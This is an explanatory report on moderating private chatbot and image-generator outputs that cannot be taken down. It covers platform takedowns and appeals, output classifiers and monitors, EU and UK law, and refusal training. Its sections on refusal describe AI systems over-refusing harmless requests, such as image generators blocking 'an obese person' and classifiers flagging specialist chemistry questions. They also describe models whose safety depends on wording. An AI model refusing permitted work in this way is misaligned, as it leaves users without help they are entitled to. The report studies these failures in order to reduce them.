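# Safety for private AI outputs that cannot be taken down

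## How platforms moderate after publication, and how a private answer is made

Content moderation is how an online service decides what its users may post or see and enforces those decisions. It developed largely on social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which deal in hosted content, meaning material that a platform stores and shows to others and can therefore remove. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators worry about many of the same things, such as threats, fraud and sexual images of children, but much of what their models make never becomes hosted content. The model produces it for one user, and the provider does not publish it. Such output is called private generation, whether it is text, images, audio or video.

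Platforms correct many of their mistakes after publication. A platform may remove a post after someone complains, and sometimes restores it after the author objects. But a chatbot's answer has usually done its good or harm by the time the user has read it.

### One post, from upload to reinstatement

When someone uploads a video to Facebook, software scans the file while it is processing. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who interviewed several of the people who built the early moderation systems, describes such scans in *The New Governors* (2018). The clearest example is PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. Its makers converted each known image to greyscale, laid a grid over it and gave every square a number. The numbers form a hash, a signature that survives alterations to the picture. A platform can compare each new upload with the hashes of known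 illegal images, of which there were around 720,000 when Klonick wrote. YouTube's Content ID similarly checks uploads against digital fingerprints of copyrighted works.

This kind of matching finds only material that somebody has already identified. For everything else, the platform has to estimate whether it breaks the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs an automatic check whenever someone posts. Most cases are simple, but people review those where the sentiment is unclear or the image depends heavily on context. Meta ranks the review queue by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

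Our video passes the scan, so Facebook publishes it. Anyone who sees it can report, or "flag", it. Facebook users were flagging over a million items a day in 2016, according to Klonick, and the vast majority broke no rule. Many flags came from quarrels within a group or from disagreement. The menus for filing a report therefore help sort the flags, so that a suicide threat goes to the front and a complaint about nudity goes to a slower queue.

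People, software, or both then review the content. In the system Klonick describes, "Tier 3" moderators, typically in call centres in countries such as India and the Philippines, did most of the daily work. Several of them often reviewed the same item, and if they disagreed, a "Tier 2" supervisor looked at it again. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters ranked above both tiers. Software has since taken over more of the work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still writing the policies and making the most complex decisions. Users can still report content and appeal.

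If the decision goes against the video, the platform removes it (a takedown) and notifies the author. The author can then usually appeal, which means asking the platform to review the decision and reverse it if it was wrong. In the European Union this is a legal right. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the video. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that no appeal is available in cases of "extreme safety concerns", and that the company also restores content when it finds a mistake itself.

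Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the share at 39% of the 45 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025. That share varied widely between services. It was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. These figures don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a case, and many wrongly removed posts are never appealed. Still, platforms evidently make millions of wrong decisions, and appeals correct many of them.

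### Moderation before and after publication

*The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), by James Grimmelmann, another legal scholar, distinguishes moderation that is automatic or manual, secret or transparent, centralised or decentralised, and before or after the fact. Klonick applies the last distinction to publication. Ex ante moderation, such as the scan at upload, happens before content appears on the site, and ex post moderation happens afterwards. Ex post moderation can be reactive, when the platform reviews content after a complaint, or proactive, when the platform looks for violations itself.

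Lawyers care a good deal about whether speech is restricted before or after it occurs. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) treat prevention as a form of censorship because it keeps objectionable speech from occurring at all, whereas punishment censures speech that has already occurred. But platforms' preference for acting after publication seems to come at least as much from practical constraints as from principle.

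The most obvious constraint on reviewing material before publication was volume. YouTube users uploaded twenty hours of video every minute in May 2009 and forty-eight hours every minute two years later. Nobody could have watched all of it first, and a service that made every user wait for a human reviewer would have lost much of its appeal. By waiting for complaints, platforms could direct reviewers' time to the small part of the material that somebody minded. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company at first relied on people to report what they saw, and its teams then reviewed individual items.

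Complaints also brought information that no scan could supply. Jud Hoffman, who formalised Facebook's early rules, told Klonick that bullying was hard to moderate because the usual definition depends on two people's history and the difference in power between them, and a moderator looking at a post knows neither. Facebook therefore relied on the complainant, and removed a post if a private individual said that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people gamed this rule, but it gave moderators a basis for deciding. Flagging also let a platform accused of censorship point to its own users as the source of the complaint.

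When a platform moderates after publication, people can see a harmful post until it is removed. In 2017 a video of the murder of an elderly man in Cleveland stayed on Facebook for more than an hour, and the company responded by announcing 3,000 more moderators. Platforms have also shifted much of their work from responding to reports to looking for violations themselves. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that in 2023, for most types of violation, the company's software found more than 90% of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. The software may still have found that content after it was published, and the percentage leaves out every harmful post that neither the software nor a user found.

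### One request to a chatbot

The text or image that a user sends to a chatbot, called a prompt, may first go through an input check. The crudest kind is a list of forbidden words. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls that the image generator Midjourney used to block terms about the human reproductive system, so a user who typed "cervix" got no picture. A more flexible check estimates the risk of the whole request. OpenAI describes sorting requests by risk in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models. If a user seems to be breaking its policies, OpenAI may withhold the answer while it runs further checks, and if those fail, the user sees nothing.

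Next, the language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text exists only as far as the latest token, so there is no complete answer to inspect until the model finishes.

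Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they can put a separate filter around the model that does the same. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) calls the training "passive" moderation and the filter "active" moderation. A generation-time refusal occurs when the model or a filter declines all or part of a request before any harmful output exists.

If the model does answer, the usual way to check its output is with an output classifier, a separate model that scores the main model's text and can stop it. The classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) takes the request and response together and returns the probability that the response is harmful. One version of *PGuard* (2026) instead uses the main model's internal state to give a score at every token, in the same pass of computation that predicts the next token. The operator decides whether PGuard responds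 to a bad score by reporting it, interrupting the answer or steering the rest of the answer in another direction.

Running a strong classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so some systems work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), research from the AI company Anthropic, describes a lightweight first classifier that screens the traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second stage instead of refusing it. A first-stage flag does not by itself deny the user an answer, so the threshold for flagging can be low. The system matched the robustness of the researchers' single-stage design with 5.4 times less added computation. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar system, in which small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model will examine.

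The next step is to display the answer. Chatbots commonly use streaming, which means showing an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Any check that runs during streaming is therefore applied to unfinished text. Designers can hold words back until a check has passed, which makes the user wait, or show them immediately, which risks displaying something the check would later reject.

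Last, the provider often logs the prompt and the answer, and can keep searching the log for misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection" as a separate layer, alongside trained refusals and classifiers. If the provider finds misuse at this stage, it may act against an account or improve later answers, but the original answer has already reached its reader.

### Thresholds and two kinds of error

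A classifier here is a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful material from harmless. It usually produces a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. Two kinds of error are possible at any threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The table works through an invented case of 1,000 outputs, 20 harmful and 980 harmless, in which the system stops whatever it flags.

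| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs stopped | 18 | 14 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless outputs stopped | 49 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs let through | 931 | 970 |
| Miss rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 49 of 980 = 5% | 10 of 980 = about 1% |

Raising the threshold lets through 39 more harmless answers and four more harmful ones. With the same classifier, no setting reduces both kinds of error at once. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged this trade-off when the company decided to require more confidence from its filters before they removed a post. In the announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*, he said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

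When a classifier scores every token, the operator can also adjust how much evidence is needed to stop a response. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can wait until it has counted *k* harmful tokens before stopping the model. With *k* = 1, a single suspicious token is enough, so the monitor misses little but raises many false alarms. A larger *k* lets more suspicious tokens through. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a related rule, counting a response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row.

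At the lower threshold in the table, the false positive rate is 5%, but 49 of the 67 stopped outputs are harmless because harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones. Platforms' published error rates also depend on what is being counted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an "enforcement precision" of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which suggests that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve is a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content that people produced in an earlier quarter. These figures are compatible because the first is based on enforcement actions and the second on hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which nobody had any reason to remove.

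A classifier's false positive rate also varies between users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested theirs on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder, specialist one. Larger classifiers generally did better, so the researchers attributed the problem to limited ability rather than a flaw in the approach. Still, a classifier could have a low average false positive rate on ordinary traffic while flagging so many specialist questions that working chemists found the product close to useless.

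### What "private" leaves open

Private generation is private only in the sense that the provider does not publish the output and no other user sees it. The provider can often see it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes human review and classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. For some business customers the provider keeps no copy, but where a log exists, the provider's software and sometimes its staff can access the conversation. Private outputs have no other viewers to report them, as posts on a platform do.

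The recipient may already have a copy of the answer. A provider can delete the answer from the chat history, but it cannot delete a screenshot, a saved file or a paragraph that the user has pasted into an email. If the user posts the output on a social platform, it becomes subject to that platform's usual moderation. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many platforms apply their existing rules for user content to such posts and place responsibility on the people who create and share them. The platform can take down the post, but it does not control the chat in which the model produced it, or what the same model will write for the next person who asks.

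## List the safeguards that are lost when nothing is published

Most safeguards on a social platform rely on a post staying in one place where many people can see it. A private answer usually has one reader, so some safeguards don't work because they depend on other viewers. Others, such as an appeal against a ban, need only a record and someone willing to review it.

### Removal and limits on reach

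If a post would draw 10,000 views without intervention and the platform removes it after 1,000, the removal prevents 90% of the exposure. A private answer has only one reader, so the provider can prevent all of the exposure before the user reads it and none afterwards. This is why a platform can still do a lot of good after a day's delay, while a chatbot provider would be too late to protect that reader.

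If 10,000 people each receive the same bad advice in private chats, it reaches as many people as a public post with 10,000 views. But the provider can't prevent the last 9,000 views by deleting one item. It has to stop 9,000 separate answers, probably worded differently, or change the model or its filters so that the advice no longer reaches users.

This arithmetic simplifies by treating every view as equally harmful. The first 1,000 people to see a defamatory post may include the victim's employer. Platforms also often act too late, because many posts draw only a few views. Some AI answers do harm only if the reader acts on them days later, which leaves time for someone to intervene.

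Platforms can also leave a post up but rank it lower so that fewer people see it. A chat provider can't do this because a chat has no audience to reduce. The provider can still attach a warning to an answer, as a platform puts a warning screen in front of a video.

Removal deadlines also lose most of their value. In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives social platforms 48 hours to take down an intimate image after someone reports it, according to a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). Search services have the same deadline to stop people from coming across the image. This could prevent many more people from seeing it, but it doesn't remove the copy held by the user who generated it.

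### Reports from people outside the conversation

A private answer has no bystanders to report it. Someone who is falsely accused in one, or shown in a fake nude image, will usually not know it exists unless the user shares it. The user can still complain, and often has good reason to if the answer was wrong or upsetting, but has little reason to report harmful material they asked for.

Private messages between people have a similar problem, but a person who receives a threat can at least report the sender. With a chatbot, the user is the only human present. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on chatbots in December 2026. It says that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, so it is hard for parents to see what is happening and for regulators to find it.

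Evidence from platforms suggests that outsiders' reports matter, even when the platform initially rejects them. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the year to March 2026 it examined more than 2,100 items that a platform had left up despite a complaint. It disagreed with the platform on 63% of them, and on 70% of those involving alleged hate speech. These figures cover only disputes that someone cared enough to pursue, so the platforms' overall record on reports is probably better.

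Reporting content does not always get it removed. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament, Arimont (2026) cites a study by the organisation HateAid of content that it considered illegal and had reported. Platforms had removed 57% of this content after HateAid used every available remedy. The share of internal complaints against negative decisions that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Private generation therefore takes away a safeguard that was unreliable but gave the company information it did not have.

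### Reasons and appeals

Platforms in the EU must give users "clear and specific" reasons for their moderation decisions, which help them decide whether to object, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. A chatbot provider can also give reasons, and when a model declines a request, the user at least knows that it declined. But the explanation may be poor. If a separate filter stopped the answer, the main model may have no information about why. A model can also give a vaguer answer than it could have, with no sign that it left something out.

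Appeals correct a very large number of errors. The 30% of complaints that succeeded in the DSA's first two years led platforms to reverse almost 50 million decisions, according to the European Commission, or nearly 70,000 a day. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal, so most of the corrected errors were presumably mistakes in applying a company's own rules. Chatbot providers also write and apply such rules, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to make far fewer mistakes.

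Running an appeal system means handling baseless complaints. Maynard found 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, over 1.5 million of them at YouTube.

The main safeguard lost in private generation is reinstatement. When a platform restores a post, people can see it again, although it may have lost most of its audience during the delay. A provider that reverses a refusal has nothing to restore and can only answer late. A researcher on a long project may not mind the delay, but someone who needed to know that evening whether two medicines were safe to take together will have gone elsewhere.

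### Independent dispute bodies

EU users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That percentage probably overstates how often the platforms were wrong. The figures from Appeals Centre Europe, which made about 10,300 decisions in its reporting year, add up to a similar win rate for users of 88%. But in 7,378 of those cases, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. In the roughly 2,900 cases where the reviewers could see the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. The European Commission's figure is 52% for the cases that dispute bodies closed in the first half of 2025.

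Winning does not guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions are not binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues examined the first reports from five dispute bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. At User Rights, the German body where Eder and Russo work, disputed content ended up as the body recommended in about 65% of cases overall, but in close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms.

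An outside reviewer of a chatbot's decisions would depend on the company even more than a reviewer of social media posts does. If a platform fails to supply a post that is still online, Appeals Centre Europe can open the user's link to it. A private chat has no link that an outsider can open. The user could send a copy, but the reviewer couldn't easily tell whether the user had edited it. Review would also be slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, which is tolerable for a banned account but close to useless for a refused question.

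### A public record

Researchers can look at public posts. The DSA adds a public database in which platforms record the reasons for their moderation decisions. Online services must also publish moderation data at least once a year, and the largest must do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

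Private conversations leave no public record. A researcher can send prompts to a chatbot and study the replies, but this doesn't show how many other people received a dangerous answer or what they had asked. The provider may know, but the public depends on what the provider chooses to release.

A change in ChatGPT's legal status in 2026 will make it a partial exception in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request data to study "systemic risks", such as risks to public health, elections and minors. Other researchers get a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which presumably includes very little of what people discuss in private.

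### How much is lost

The table sets out the result for an output that stays in the chat.

| Safeguard | What remains in private generation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by bystanders | Nothing, since nobody else sees the output | Wholly |
| Reports by victims | A complaint if the victim happens to learn of the output | Almost wholly |
| Reports by the recipient | A complaint to the provider | Hardly at all |
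| Removal | Deletion from the chat history, after the first reading | Almost wholly |
| Limits on reach | Warnings, but no audience to reduce | Wholly, apart from warnings |
| Reasons given to the user | An explanation of a refusal or ban, if the provider offers one | Partly |
| Appeal with reinstatement | A late answer or a restored account | Partly |
| Independent dispute bodies | Outside review, if the provider agrees to it and shares the chat | Almost wholly at present |
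| Public record | Data that the provider publishes or must give to approved researchers | Largely |

A provider can't bring back the bystanders, but it could explain its refusals, hear appeals and send disputed cases to an outside reviewer. These three safeguards are weak in private generation mostly because companies have not built them and the law has not required them.

Even after an answer appears, a complaint from the user can lead to a review if the provider keeps logs, and the review may reveal a fault that the provider can fix before the next person asks.

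Accounts are the best example of something that can still be corrected when outputs are private, because an account continues to exist after its owner has read an answer. Suspending it can prevent further misuse, and restoring it after a mistaken suspension gives the owner back nearly everything except the lost time. Appeals against bans can therefore work about as well for a chatbot as for a social network.

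Appeals work rather badly on social networks, at least once they go outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, it had been able to decide fewer than 150 of them on the content, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. In the other cases, the platforms mostly did not provide the content that had led to the ban, and sometimes they told the reviewers that they could not find it. A log makes review possible, but if only the provider can read it, nobody else can use it to find the provider's mistakes.

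### Where a chatbot falls under the Digital Services Act

The moderation rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to particular kinds of service. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public at the users' request.

Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that a user stores with it, as long as the service does not know about the material or acts quickly to remove it after finding out. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, normally by giving its exact location, such as a web address. Article 17 requires hosting services to tell users why they restricted the users' content or accounts.

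Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms. Article 20 gives users the right to complain to the platform itself, with at least six months to do so. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Article 21 sets up the independent dispute bodies.

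A private answer fits these rules poorly. The user provides the prompt, but the provider's model writes the answer, so the answer is not obviously information that the user provided. The provider doesn't spread it to the public. An outsider can't give the location of a conversation in someone else's account. A saved chat history arguably involves hosting, at least of the user's own prompts and files, but it would still be hard to derive a right to appeal a refusal from that, because a refusal does not restrict anything the user has stored.

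On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the DSA on the basis of its search function. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, called this a first for an AI chatbot. Services qualify for this tier when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The tier now contains 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users.

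From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of the service, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. The duties in Articles 16, 17, 20 and 21 apply to hosting services and platforms, so being designated a search engine does not trigger them. The designation therefore gives no clear right of appeal to a person who thinks ChatGPT wrongly refused a request. Search engines can still run complaint systems. Maynard found 17.8 million internal complaints recorded for Google Search in half a year, though Google did not disclose how many succeeded.

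The designation's reach beyond search is not settled. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission will accept this.

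The choice of label also affects liability. Stan points out that the platform label would have come with the "safe harbour" protection in Article 6. The Commission might classify a chatbot inside a social network differently. One of its officials told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is.

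### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves a similar gap. It requires services to reduce the risk of illegal content, remove such content when it appears and protect children from harmful material. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from Ofcom, which enforces the Act, a chatbot is covered if it lets users share material with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornography. A chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search and can't generate pornography is not covered. If a user posts a chatbot's output on a social platform, the Act treats it like any other post.

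Whether the Act covers a product depends on its features, not on how dangerous its answers are. If two chatbots gave the same encouragement to a suicidal teenager, the Act would cover only the one with web search. This distinction has already affected enforcement. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains that in February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate the company behind the standalone Grok app but continued to investigate the social network X.

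The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers close this gap by extending the Online Safety Act to "AI services", a term broad enough to include standalone chatbots. On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use the power. It covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Once the rules apply, Ofcom will be able to fine providers up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

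The proposals concern illegal content, so they would help people harmed by chatbots more than people whom chatbots wrongly refuse. Either way, Ofcom doesn't settle individual disputes. It uses complaints to judge whether a service is doing enough overall, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026).

### Can these laws reach the design of a model?

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that both laws have a more basic problem than their definitions. Platform regulation assumes that a company provides a tool and its users create the content, so a regulator can require removal or penalize the user without looking closely at the tool. A generative model undermines this division because the company's own system makes the harmful material on request. Removing one output leaves the model able to produce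 more. The essay concludes that regulators should control what models can generate.

The essay is about a chatbot built into a social network, where removal was at least possible. Its argument is stronger for private generation, where there is usually nothing to take down. The argument describes Articles 6, 16 and 17 of the DSA well, since all three apply to material that a user has stored.

But it underrates the duties to assess risk. Article 34 requires the largest services to examine risks from their design or functioning. Vermeulen and Lemoine think this could allow scrutiny of a model from its training data to the way it ranks and cites sources. Without needing a published post as evidence, a regulator could ask why a chatbot gives dangerous instructions so readily and whether the provider's safeguards are adequate. The Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, as the Just Security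 essay acknowledges. So the existing laws can reach design, at least for the services they cover, though Article 34 doesn't extend to an image generator with only a million users.

In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller warns that vague design duties, such as requirements to improve "systems" or "risk mitigation", can push companies to suppress lawful speech. Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT how a platform should comply with the DSA. Its advice was to act against "harmful" as well as illegal content and to monitor users' posts proactively, even though EU law bars governments from requiring general monitoring. This is weak evidence of what the DSA requires, but Keller argues more persuasively that the advice was plausible and that a cautious compliance department might well reach the same conclusion.

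In a private chat, that caution would lead to over-refusal, where the model declines requests it should have answered. When platforms remove too much, authors object, and platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions as a result. A provider whose model refuses too much may hear little about it, because users can rephrase the question or try another chatbot.

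## Decide what the model should refuse, and how sure to be

A provider that can't take back an answer has to decide beforehand whether to give it. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so the provider has to decide what the model should refuse and how likely harm must be before it refuses.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the trained model, a check on the user's input, or a product rule that applies only to certain users or conversations.

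A trained model can decline a request in its own words, or an input check can reject the request before the model receives it. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to each of five image generators, mostly asking for realistic pictures of people. The generators blocked 24% of the 805 attempts, usually by rejecting the prompt and less often by withholding an image they had made. More than one of them blocked "an obese person" and "a person with severe acne". Image generators have changed a lot since then, but a prompt check can still easily reject a request that was unlikely to produce a harmful picture.

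Outsiders often can't easily tell which part of a product refused a request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models identical biology research questions. Judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude models to "safety policy". Changing the general instructions at the start of the chat moved the Claude models' refusal rates by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models they tried. The researchers concluded that the Claude refusals came mainly from the systems through which users reach the model, not the model itself. A provider that wants to correct mistaken refusals should therefore log which component refused, because retraining the model won't correct refusals made by a separate filter.

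A product rule changes what the same model will answer for a particular user or at a particular time. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). Anyone the system estimates to be under 18 now automatically gets a stricter version of the product, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

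Other rules depend on what the user has said recently. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. A question about medicine doses may look ordinary until ChatGPT has a note that the user talked about suicide the day before. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these percentages how often the model still fails. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make the model refuse a harmless question, and the user might not know why.

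### How refusal training works

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI also trained its earlier reasoning models to consult its content policy. It gave a model the policy along with the request, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and then trained on both with the policy removed from the request, so that the model had to learn to recall it.

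Under this approach, the decision depended mainly on whether the request was safe. The model should comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how this goes wrong. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when they phrased the request like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information beginning with "Tell me how to light" the compound.

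### Judging the answer instead

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can without writing anything unsafe. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers an alternative. OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5. On the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

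The company also rewrote its policy on illegal behaviour. The old policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms. The user's intent still matters when it is explicit. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even the general information it would give to others.

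During reinforcement learning, one grader gives the answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a careful general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. These rewards encourage the model to look for the careful answer. But a very helpful answer with a minor violation could score 1 and 0.7, and its reward of 0.7 would beat the careful answer's. The method therefore discourages serious violations much more than minor ones.

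### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

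In the matched pair, safe completion made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on other prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides safe completion.

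GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for private generation because nobody can remove the unsafe answers a model does give.

OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour, without showing them its policy. For the matched pair of models, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. So the method by itself seems to have improved safety slightly and helpfulness a lot.

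Independent tests of later models are less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same but the apparent intent is harmless, ambiguous or malicious. It scored helpfulness from 0 to 1, counting any unsafe answer as 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56, and the average was 0.42. A perfect score is unrealistic because a model can often do little to help with a malicious request safely.

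Their most useful finding is that models responded to ambiguous requests more safely when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. Only 19% of those answers were unsafe, compared with 58% of high-level answers on the original topic and 52% of direct answers. A high-level answer can still reveal a weak spot or a mechanism that somebody could exploit. If this is right, leaving out the steps is a poor safety rule, and developers should train models to look for a related, safer task that they can help with in full.

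The models were also inconsistent. When Uppaal and colleagues worded the same ambiguous request in five different ways, the model answered all five safely in only 53% of cases. In 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. Even when GPT-5.4 had already given an unsafe answer, it often replied, when asked separately, that it should have limited its help. These results rely on an automated grader whose harm ratings for ambiguous requests differed from people's by 0.78 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. People's ratings differed from each other by 0.56, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

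Safe completion was even rarer when prompts combined text with images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest average safe-completion rate of any model family, at 7.9%.

### How sure to be

The provider also has to decide how likely harm must be before the model refuses. Let *p* be the probability that an answer would cause harm, *H* the severity of that harm, and *R* the loss from refusing a harmless request. On a platform, later corrections reduce both the harm and the loss. Let *a* be the share of *H* that removal would avert, and *b* the share of *R* that an appeal would recover.

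The expected cost of letting the material through is *p*(1 − *a*)*H*. The expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*R*. Blocking is better when the cost of letting it through is higher, which happens when

*p* > (1 − *b*)*R* / ((1 − *b*)*R* + (1 − *a*)*H*)

Suppose the harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so *H* = 100 and *R* = 1. The table gives the threshold with and without each kind of correction.

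| | *a* | *b* | Block when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and appeals both work | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Only removal works | 0.9 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Only appeals work | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
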